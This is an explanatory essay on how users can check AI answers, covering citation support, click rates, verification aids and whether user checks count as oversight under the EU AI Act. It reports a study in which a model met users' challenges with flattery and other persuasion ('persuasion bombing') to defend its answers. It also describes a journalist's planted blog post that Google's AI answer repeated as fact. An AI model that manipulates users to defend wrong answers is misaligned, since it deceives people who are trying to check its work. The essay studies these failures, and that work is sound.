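Users can get one sign that an answer may be wrong by asking the same question again and seeing whether the answer changes. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. A user who had asked twice would have seen that at least one answer was a guess.

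Longer answers to the same question vary even when nothing is wrong. Pu and colleagues asked the models each question three times, in fresh conversations. They measured overlap as the number of items two answers shared, divided by the number that appeared in either. For GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT, the average overlap was 18% for cited web pages, 59% for medical concepts the patient had not raised, and 75% for levels of care, such as self-care or the emergency department.

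The study did not score the answers for accuracy, so it does not show how well disagreement predicts error. Different web pages may support the same claim, so a change in the pages cited is a weak reason to worry. A patient who is told to rest at home the first time and to go to hospital the second time has a much better reason to call someone.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is less informative, because a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the right answer is 1.

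### Fewer warnings, with something to do

Hedging can drive users away or have little effect on them, which is the practical objection to all these signals. In Kim's experiment, participants who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 without hedges), and one complained that it was "very non-committal". In Warren's experiment, a low-confidence label barely changed people's opinion of an answer.

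Some of that distrust was deserved, since Kim's AI was wrong half the time. Confident errors also reduce trust once people discover them. One of Warren's interviewees said that after a confident wrong answer, "I would probably not use AI again." But users seldom discover errors in medical advice, so a developer has less commercial reason to hedge on medical questions than on trivia.

A better reply is to warn rarely. Take the earlier example, in which a wrong answer costs $200 and a check costs $5 and catches half of all errors. Suppose 5 answers in 100 are wrong, and the user checks every answer that carries a warning:

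| Answers with a warning | Wrong answers among them | Cost of checking | Losses avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| 50 | 5 | $250 | $500 | $250 |
| 10 | 4 | $50 | $400 | $350 |

The warning that appears least often is the most useful, even though it misses one wrong answer. The user is also most likely to heed it, because four in ten of the answers it flags are wrong. Both advantages depend entirely on how well the system can tell wrong answers from right ones. Ten warnings placed at random would catch half a wrong answer on average and would not help her.

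The warning should also be specific and give her something to do. For example, "If you take a water tablet such as furosemide, ask a pharmacist before you take naproxen" identifies the missing fact and the person to ask, while "I'm not sure" leaves her to work out what is doubtful and how to resolve it. This kind of warning also works without a percentage. None of these experiments tested a warning that was rare, specific and tied to an action, so the argument for it relies on the arithmetic and on the failures of the alternatives.

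The main danger of warning users about some answers is that they may assume the others are safe. Kim's experiment gives limited evidence against this. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, participants who had seen first-person hedges on other questions still answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% for participants who never saw a hedge. But the first group saw hedges on half of the AI's answers, which may have kept them more alert than a warning on one answer in ten would.

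## Sources and tools for checking an answer

Many AI answers now come with citations, usually links to web pages. A citation gives the user something besides her own knowledge to check the answer against, but it helps only if the page exists, supports the claim, and she opens it. AI summaries in search results are the best-measured case, because researchers can collect thousands of them along with the pages they cite.

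### Real pages that don't back the claim

Made-up sources are now a minor problem in search summaries. A chatbot that answers from memory can invent a reference, as the two New York lawyers found out, but Google's AI Overviews link to pages the search engine has found. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 of these summaries in March and April 2026. They captured the text of more than 99% of the cited pages, excluding social media, which they did not try to collect.

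Whether the pages support the summaries is a bigger problem. Xu and colleagues split the summaries into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with all the pages its summary cited:

| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Support for the claim | 89.0% |
| Nothing about it | 7.0% |
| A contradiction | 2.7% |
| Conflicting information | 1.4% |

One summary described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The figure of 11% for claims without proper support is probably too high, because some of the missing support may have been on social media and weather pages had often changed by the time the researchers downloaded them.

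A newer audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), found much weaker support for answers to health questions. In September 2026, the researchers sent Google about 3,600 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test with marking criteria written by doctors. The cited pages supported 47.1% of the statements whose citations the researchers could check, or an estimated 56.7% after they corrected for their software's strictness. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head, Google's summary said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

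Xu and colleagues found support for about 95% of health claims, but they checked only 74 summaries. They used trending searches, which are mostly a few words long, while half of the HealthBench questions had more than 30 words. They also counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the summary backed it. Agnoli and colleagues looked at the pages cited for that statement, a stricter measure that is closer to what a user finds when she clicks the link beside a sentence.

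AI search summaries can become more accurate and harder to check at the same time. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, describes a test in which the AI startup Oumi put 4,326 factual questions to Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Google objected that the test questions contain errors and don't resemble real searches.

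One of the wrong answers gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The correct year is 1986. The summary linked to a Facebook page that didn't mention the opening, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. A user who opened all three would still not have known which year was right.

### What a good citation leaves out

Agnoli and colleagues expected summaries with better-supported statements to score higher on the doctors' criteria, but found no relationship between the two. Summaries without any citations did about as well as the rest. One possible reason is that the model writes the answer largely from what it learned in training, and the system then finds pages that match it.

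Another reason is that a citation can only support what the summary includes. Of the accuracy points the summaries lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for errors in what they stated.

The stated errors were not trivial, though. For 2,065 of the questions, the doctors had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the summaries made at least one such claim. Summaries did better on emergencies, advising care with the right urgency in 94.9% of cases. (GPT-4.1 did the marking, and in a check it agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another.)

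A source can also support a false claim. The journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post saying he had won a hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, an event he had invented. A day later, Google's answer to a question about the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists ranked him first and cited his victory. A user who checked that answer against the blog post would have found the same false claim.

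### How often people open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) recorded the browsing of 900 consenting American adults during March 2025. They clicked on a source cited in an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

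Searches that produce summaries differ from other searches; for example, they are longer. But when Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Pew data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, the gap in clicks on ordinary results remained after they allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits. The 1% figure may be slightly low, because the researchers counted only the first three sources in each summary.

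An experiment has since shown that the summaries themselves reduce clicks. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people to install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension hid the AI Overviews from some of them, chosen at random.

| Searches that triggered a summary | Summary shown | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
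| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

AI search summaries cut clicks by 38%, and almost all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page. People were equally satisfied with their searches with or without them. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, a later account by Agarwal and Sen, puts the fall at 39.8%. It also reports that people who clicked through after seeing a summary spent about as long on the websites as people who saw none, so there is no sign that they were checking the summaries unusually carefully.

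Citations help users catch few errors when people rarely open them. Suppose 1,000 people read a summary, 9% of the summaries are wrong, and people open a cited source 1% of the time, whether the summary is right or wrong. On average, about one of the 90 people with a wrong answer will open a source. This low rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Someone who wants to know how long a film lasts has little reason to open a source, and a doubtful user may run another search instead.

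### A whole article, a few passages or an explanation

A user who does open a source still has to find the relevant part. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) from Australia's national science agency tested two ways of making this easier. They showed 162 members of the American public answers that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One wrong answer gave Alberta as the location of a study of a Scottish grouse.

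One group could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers people accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
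| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but they conceal very different mistakes. The last two rows of the table follow from the two above them. If people accept a share r of the right answers and a share w of the wrong ones, then

accepted = 0.7r + 0.3w

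correct = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w).

Subtracting one from the other gives w = (accepted − correct + 0.3) ÷ 0.6. For the explanation group, w is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 60%.

The explanations misled people largely because the researchers told the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate". The model therefore often defended wrong answers, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. Participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they thought they were getting a second opinion. They also had no article to compare the explanation with.

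Irons and colleagues offer the more general reason that paragraphs help people gather information but leave the decision to them, while an explanation also recommends a decision, so people think less about the evidence. The trust ratings fit this account. People given explanations trusted the AI that had answered more than people given the article or the paragraphs did (5.4 out of 7, against 4.1 and 4.3), although they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted what they read. Explanations also raised acceptance most for lists and summaries, which are harder to check than a place name.

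This was closer to what happens when a user asks a chatbot to explain an answer it has just given than to a fair test of AI checking in general. A model told to look for errors might have found them.

The best aid also depends on how often the answers are wrong. If only 5% were wrong and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would be right about 95% of the time with explanations, 90% with the article and 84% with the paragraphs. But people given explanations would still accept 60% of the wrong answers. The paragraphs would therefore still be safer for a question about the dose of a medicine, where accepting a wrong answer is usually much worse than doubting a right one.

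### Doctors and convincing citations

Experts can also misjudge citations. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports a study of 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer and its sources from CORA, a system that looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own.

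The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Much depended on whether they thought that at least one source supported CORA:

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

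The doctors reasonably gave weight to the citations. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors judged a source supportive, compared with 66% of the others. When a source seemed to support CORA, the doctors corrected 93 wrong answers and gave up only 15 right ones. But they couldn't tell those 15 cases from the rest by looking at the citation.

The bottom row of the table covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomly assign which wrong answers had convincing sources. A doctor who was already unsure of her answer may have been both more easily convinced by a source and more willing to switch. Doctors switched to the wrong answer more often when a source seemed to support it, but the study does not show how much of the difference the sources caused.

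Chanda and colleagues tested no lay users, so their figure of 8 in 23 should not be applied to that group. A patient seldom starts with a correct diagnosis that a citation could lead her to abandon. She would probably find it harder than a dermatologist would to notice that a cited page describes a different type of rash, but she may never read the page, whereas the doctors had to rate every source. It still seems likely that a relevant-looking source can make a wrong answer more convincing to lay users, since this apparently happened even with people who knew the subject. The source may have this effect even if users don't read it. Agnoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted AI answers more when the answers came with citations.

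### A button that checks the answer

A developer can also build the check into the chatbot, so the user doesn't have to find and interpret a source. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and got a wrong answer, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

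People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, much as people in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues agreed more with a warm chatbot. Liao and Sundar also varied the help people had with checking. Some saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, some could choose whether to click it, and the rest had no help.

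The icon, in effect a disclaimer, did not reduce trust on its own. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. When clicking was optional, nearly half of people clicked it.

That is far more than the 1% of visits in which Pew's searchers opened a cited source. Clicking the button probably took less effort than reading a web page, and these people also knew they were testing a product and had asked only one question. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day may soon stop clicking.

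The chatbot in the experiment was always wrong, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment therefore could not show whether a button helps people keep trusting right answers. People who chose to click may also have been more suspicious from the start. The button is only as reliable as the check behind it, and users have to take that check on trust, whether a person or a second AI does it.

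### Making people pause or answer first

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts users before they can accept an AI's answer. It may delay the answer, require users to give their own view first, or ask them to consider risks and alternatives. If a patient has to write down whether she thinks naproxen is safe for her before she sees the AI's answer, she may remember her other tablets, which a confident answer could lead her to overlook.

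In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built another version for food scientists, which shows them the evidence the system has looked up before it shows the answer. This makes some faults visible even to people without expertise. When someone asked an earlier version of the tool why spinach is good for gout, its table of recognised terms included gout but not spinach, so anyone who looked could have seen that the system had not searched for spinach. Six people with food-science experience tried the new tool, and some found discrepancies between answers and evidence. But Lee and colleagues concluded that users cannot check information missing from both the evidence and their own knowledge.

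Recording an answer before seeing the AI's does not always protect users from its errors either. The dermatologists all did this, yet they abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support the wrong one. They might have abandoned more otherwise, but the study had no group that saw CORA's answer first. A lay user's first answer is also less likely to be right than a dermatologist's, and a patient who has written down a wrong guess may cling to it when the chatbot corrects her.

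Pauses also take up time on every answer, right or wrong. Suppose a chatbot delays each answer by ten seconds, 4% of its answers are wrong, and the delay leads a user to catch an additional one in five of those wrong answers. She then catches one more mistake for every 125 answers, which takes about 21 minutes of waiting plus the time she spends checking. That is worthwhile for drug doses but not for film trivia.

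A developer who adds pauses may also lose users. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, a third group had all its Google searches redirected to AI Mode, a chatbot version of search. Far more people dropped out of this group than the other two, by removing the extension or installing another to get around it, even though removing it early meant losing a bonus. Being forced to use a chatbot is different from having to wait for one, but users who dislike a pause can easily switch to a rival chatbot without it. Developers therefore have good reason to reserve pauses for questions where a mistake could do serious harm.

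### Asking the chatbot whether it is sure

The cheapest check is to ask the chatbot, "Are you sure?" The reply is useful only if the chatbot backs down more often when it is wrong. In an invented example, a chatbot is right 90% of the time. When asked whether it is sure, it backs down on 5% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones:

| Out of 1,000 answers | Stands by it | Backs down |
|---|---|---|
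| 900 right | 855 | 45 |
| 100 wrong | 80 | 20 |

If the chatbot keeps its answer, the chance that the answer is right rises only from 90% to 91%. If it withdraws the answer, the original is still right 69% of the time (45 out of 65), so a user who drops every withdrawn answer will lose more right answers than wrong ones.

Arguing with a chatbot can make matters worse. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they challenged answers they believed were wrong, the more persuasion techniques the model used, including flattery. The study calls this "persuasion bombing". Chatbots can also give in too easily. Axios notes that many users have seen one admit a mistake and then make another.

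The consultants were professionals with some basis for their objections. A patient with only a vague doubt is less able to counter a fluent defence of the answer, and may end up more confident in a wrong answer than if she had not questioned it. Newer models may handle challenges better, but a user who cannot judge the original answer will also struggle to judge the defence.

It is probably better to ask for something she can check outside the conversation. She can ask for the exact sentence that supports a claim and a link to the page, then search the page for that sentence. This gives her something similar to the paragraphs shown to the readers who accepted the fewest wrong answers in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. She can also ask what would make the advice wrong, such as which medicines are unsafe to take with naproxen. If the list includes water tablets such as furosemide, she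 can check for them among the boxes in her cupboard. The chatbot's list may be incomplete, though, and studies that test this kind of question on patients are hard to find.

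## Whether a user's check counts as oversight

A patient who asks a chatbot which medicines are unsafe to take with naproxen, then checks her cupboard and finds furosemide, may save herself serious harm. But her check doesn't change the chatbot, so the next patient who asks about naproxen will still get the same incomplete advice. It is therefore doubtful whether a company can count such checks as supervision of its product.

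### Verification, consent, audit and oversight

Four activities are easy to confuse here:

| Activity | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Finds out whether one answer is right | A patient compares the answer with the leaflet in the packet |
| Consent | Accepts a risk she knows about | A patient knows that some answers are wrong and uses the chatbot anyway |
| Audit | Marks a set of answers against a standard | Researchers score 500 stored answers about painkillers |
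| Oversight | Watches how the system behaves and can correct or stop it | A chief pharmacist sees that the chatbot keeps missing water tablets and takes it offline |

An audit contributes to oversight only if somebody can act on its results. Agnoli and colleagues examined thousands of Google's health summaries, but only Google could change them.

Consent is a poor substitute for any of the others. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, people who take part in real-world tests of AI systems must agree freely and specifically, after learning everything relevant to their decision. Clicking "I agree" without knowing how often the chatbot is wrong about medicines falls far short of that standard. Even a fully informed user doesn't make an answer more accurate by accepting the risk that it is wrong.

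### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects. They say its main purpose is to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do this effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. How much of each she needs depends on the context, which differs, for example, between a patient at home and a pharmacist at work who ask the same chatbot about taking naproxen after ibuprofen.

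Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference. The patient has plenty in her own case, because she can choose not to take the tablet, but almost none over what the chatbot tells other people. The pharmacist can disregard the answer on behalf of every customer she serves, and may be able to persuade her employer to withdraw the chatbot. Sterz and colleagues don't insist on a stop button for every system, and for software that assesses university applications, they think it might be enough if the overseer can disregard its output and forward problems to the provider. By that standard, a patient with a "report" button could have causal power too, if someone reads the reports. If nobody does, the button is what they call a pseudo-option, which only seems to influence the system.

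Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. The patient knows which tablets she takes but doesn't know that furosemide matters. The pharmacist does, and can find out whether she takes it by asking one routine question. But neither of them can learn from one conversation how the chatbot answers other people who take the same tablets.

Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can undermine it, and so can work dull enough to make anyone's mind wander. A patient awake with back pain at three in the morning may lack self-control, and so may a pharmacist who has just read 200 correct answers in a row. A chatbot can therefore become harder to oversee as it becomes more reliable.

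Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. The patient doesn't want to be harmed, but she wants relief, so she has a reason to hope that the answer is yes. The pharmacist wants to protect her customers but may also want to keep the queue moving. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a hiring manager who has to invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely. An employer can improve the pharmacist's work in this way, but the patient isn't checking the answer as part of a job.

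According to Sterz and colleagues, a person with the first three of these (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) is also morally responsible for the outcome. A patient who could not have known that furosemide mattered is therefore not morally responsible for missing it, even if she was shown a notice to check the answer. Sterz and colleagues warn against using this definition in law, where courts apply their own tests.

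Overseers seem to notice whether they have a meaningful choice. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants supervised a system in which a drone crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. A patient with no doctor to ask still has a choice, since going without the tablet is a real option, though an unattractive one. But if she can't tell which option is safer, having a choice does little to make her an effective overseer.

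### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The AI Act's oversight rules apply only to AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 14, in the European Commission's online text, places duties on providers, meaning the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

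- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Most of this corresponds to causal power, epistemic access and self-control. The law barely addresses intentions, though heavy penalties give organisations a reason to take the duties seriously. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the list covers understanding a system's output but not its input. The omission is serious in the furosemide case, where the fault lies in the input.

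For software that identifies people remotely, for example from their faces, Article 14 of the Act requires verification in addition to oversight. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. Legislators evidently did not think that being able to override the software was enough for these systems.

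Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, report serious incidents, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

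A patient at home has none of these duties. Article 3 defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". The Commission's first draft called deployers "users", and the European Parliament proposed the new word to avoid confusion with end users. The exception for personal use is sensible, because a patient could hardly keep logs or investigate incidents, but it makes it hard to present her as the overseer the Act provides for.

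Suppose a pharmacy chain offers its customers a high-risk chatbot. The chain is the deployer, and it can't meet its oversight duty by telling customers to check the answers, because it hasn't trained them or given them authority over the system. If a patient uses the developer's own chatbot directly, there may be no deployer. The developer would still have to design the system for oversight, but on a plain reading, Article 26 would not require anyone to appoint an overseer.

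Many health questions will fall outside these rules because classification depends heavily on what the provider intends the system to be used for. Software that a company sells as a medical device may count as high-risk, while a general chatbot that patients ask about their medication probably won't.

The oversight duties are also not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that other parts of the Act already apply. These include the transparency duties in Article 50, which the law firm COBALT stresses in *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

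| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Organisations support AI literacy among their staff (Article 4) | 2 February 2025; weaker wording since July 2026 |
| Transparency, including telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Anyone may complain about a breach of the Act (Article 85) | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
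| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market when the oversight duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The literacy duty covers staff and others who operate a system on the organisation's behalf, so it doesn't require organisations to teach customers how to check an answer. Since July 2026, organisations have had to take measures to support their staff's literacy but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

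### The argument against counting users' checks

The case against treating a user's check as oversight has four premises:

1. An overseer sees how the system behaves across many cases, while a user sees only her own.
2. An overseer can correct or stop the system, while a user cannot.
3. An overseer knows enough to recognise a fault, while a user may not.
4. An overseer protects other people, while a user bears the harm herself if her check fails.
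5. So a user's check is not oversight.

Even a frequent user may see too few answers to catch errors. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 1% of the time and she asks it 50 questions. The chance that all 50 answers are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so she will probably see no errors, even if she could spot every one. If she does find one, she can't tell whether it was a fluke or thousands of people have received the same bad advice. And however many questions she asks, she won't discover a fault that affects only people with a condition she doesn't have.

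A user has full power over whether to act on the system's answer, so the claim that she can't correct the system needs qualifying. Sterz and colleagues count power over a system's effects as well as power over the system itself, so she may meet their condition for the effects on herself. She can also persuade the chatbot to correct itself within a conversation, as the Oxford participant with the kidney stone did. But the chatbot can still give the same wrong answer to someone else.

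Some users know enough to check the answers they get, such as a housing lawyer who asks about her own rent increase. But even if she catches every mistake, she can't see or change what the system tells other tenants. The argument that a user's check isn't oversight therefore applies to experts too. An uninformed user's check may also fail as verification.

The weakest reason to deny that a user's check counts as oversight is that the user bears the harm. A pilot who misses a fault in the autopilot may die in the crash, but we still regard the pilot as overseeing it. If anything, being at risk gives people a reason to be careful. The real objection is that when a user's check fails and she bears the loss, the company that could have fixed the fault may never hear about it, and has less reason to pay for better checks.

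The argument is sound on its first two premises alone if oversight means supervising the system and not just one of its answers. Someone could define the word more loosely and say that each user oversees the system's effect on her. That would be harmless as long as the company didn't then claim that somebody was supervising the whole system.

### What users bring that professionals lack

Users have some advantages over professionals. A patient knows what is in her cupboard, whether she has been drinking, and how the last painkiller affected her. A pharmacist knows only what the patient says, and the visits in Saudi Arabia and Sweden suggest that many pharmacy staff ask very little. In principle, a patient prompted well by a chatbot could consider more of the relevant facts than a hurried professional would.

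Users also have the strongest motive to get the decision right. A patient who acts on a bad answer may end up in hospital, while an employee who approves one may face a reprimand. The patient has no sales target or queue of customers, and she can spend an hour on a question that a professional would give one minute.

Above all, the decision belongs to the user. An adult may refuse a medicine her doctor recommends, and she may also rely on an imperfect source after weighing the risks. Requiring a professional to approve every answer would take away that choice. It would also deny her answers she couldn't have gotten from a professional, such as one about her lease at midnight, when no lawyer would have helped her.

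These are good reasons to let people use chatbots directly and to help them check the answers, but weaker reasons to call that checking oversight. The patient's knowledge of her circumstances helps only if she knows which of them matter. Her motive is strong only when she realises how much is at stake, and participants in the Oxford trial often didn't.

The right to decide is a reason to respect consent, but consent is different from oversight. An airline passenger may choose whether to board, but her choice does not replace an engine inspection or relieve the airline of doing one. She can choose sensibly only if somebody competent has inspected the engines or she knows that nobody has.

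### Thirty reports for 10,000 errors

Users might still oversee a system jointly. One patient can't tell whether a bad answer is part of a pattern, but a company that collects reports from all its users could. How well this works depends on how many errors users notice and how many they report. If a chatbot gives N answers, a share e of them are wrong, users notice a share n of the errors and report a share r of those they notice, then the expected number of reports is

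N × e × n × r.

Suppose the chatbot gives a million answers, of which 1% are wrong. Users notice 30% of the errors and report 1% of the ones they notice. The company receives

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 30 reports

for 10,000 errors. These rates are invented, and measured rates of how often chatbot users report errors are hard to find.

Thirty reports can be enough to expose some faults. A company doesn't need to hear about every wrong answer if many have the same cause, because one repair then fixes them all. The trouble is that users notice some kinds of error far more readily than others. The 10,000 errors might divide up like this:

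| Fault | Wrong answers | Users who notice | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency number for the wrong country | 2,000 | 1,800 | 18 |
| No warning about furosemide | 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Everything else | 6,000 | 1,180 | 11.8 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30 |

Any competent team would notice eighteen complaints about emergency numbers. The missing furosemide warning is just as common, but there is about an 82% chance that nobody reports it. After receiving 30 reports in total, the company might fix the phone numbers and conclude that its users had found the main problem. If reporting were easier and users reported 10% of the errors they noticed, the company could expect 180 reports about phone numbers but only two about furosemide. User reports are therefore much better at exposing visible faults than hidden ones, and the hidden ones include much of what makes medical advice risky.

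Users will also report some correct answers. If they wrongly doubt 1% of the 990,000 correct answers and report 1% of those, they would add 99 mistaken reports to the 30 genuine ones, and fewer than one report in four would identify a real error. Someone with the relevant knowledge has to sort the reports, find what caused the real errors and change the system. When a company employs people to do this, users' checks become a useful part of its oversight, but the people who handle the reports do most of the work.

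Users also have little reason to report errors to a company that never responds. Lo (2026), in *The AI Answer Economy in Education and Research*, argues that institutions offering AI answers should treat correction as part of their governance, including who makes corrections and where to record them. One measure he proposes is "correction latency", the time between identifying a substantive error and publishing a visible correction. Lo is writing about universities and libraries, but a company could measure the same thing for a health chatbot. With a public record of corrections, a patient who found an error could also see whether somebody had already reported and fixed it.

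Under the AI Act, users can also complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can do so. In *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, the Commission calls individuals' complaints "an essential contribution" to enforcement. Article 85, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires authorities to take complaints into account in their work. A complainant seems to need neither legal standing nor proof of damage, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded*.

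This route is of limited use for catching wrong answers because the complaint has to be about a breach of the Act, and a bad answer about naproxen is not in itself a breach. Until the rules for high-risk systems apply, a user also can't complain that a provider has neglected its duty to make oversight possible.

### Whether professionals meet the standard

If users fall short as overseers, replacing them with trained professionals may not be enough, as Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world on how people should supervise software used by governments, such as tools that help judges decide whom to release before trial. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement about each output, which is closer to verification.

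Green found that policies take three approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, but an agency can get around this restriction by having an employee approve the output without thinking about it. Others give officials discretion to depart from the software's advice. The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" oversight, in which officials understand the software, can overrule it, and weigh all the relevant information.

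In Green's view, most of the evidence suggests people can't do any of this reliably. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they really were. American judges often overruled software that recommended releasing a defendant, and made decisions that were harsher overall and sometimes more racially unequal. Telling professionals to be more sceptical of software would not fix both the officers' excessive trust and the judges' harmful overrides.

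Green also argues that the task is inherently difficult. Organisations usually adopt software because it outperforms people in some respect, then ask the same people to catch its mistakes. Most patients are already in this position, and more professionals are entering it as chatbots improve.

Green's conclusion is a little too bleak for the professionals who check AI answers, who can be useful even if they can't be relied on to catch every error. Much of his evidence concerns risk scores and facial recognition, where an official has no quick way to find out whether the software is right. By contrast, a pharmacist who doubts a chatbot's answer about two drugs can look up the combination. Green also acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by software of the kind he studied. The dermatologists who used CORA gained more than they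 lost, even though convincing sources misled some of them.

The four conditions also help explain why professional checks fail, since a professional title doesn't guarantee any of them. Most of the Saudi pharmacists had the necessary knowledge but didn't stop to use it, which suggests a failure of self-control or intentions, or a lack of time. The Swedish counsellors who asked too few questions lacked epistemic access to the case.

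A professional, however, works for an organisation that can correct these failures. An employer can lengthen appointments, require a standard question about other medicines, or retrain someone who keeps missing drug interactions. Nobody can do the same for millions of patients at home, most of whom never learn that they missed anything.

An organisation can also use its professionals badly. Suppose the pharmacy chain whose chatbot answers 5,000 customers a week requires one pharmacist to approve every answer before it goes out. Working 40 hours a week on nothing else, she would have 28.8 seconds per answer. She could not question the customer in that time, or even look up many of the drugs. Yet every answer would carry her approval, and if one harmed someone, she would be the obvious person to blame.

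In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls a person in the user's position a moral crumple zone. Such a person takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it, and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

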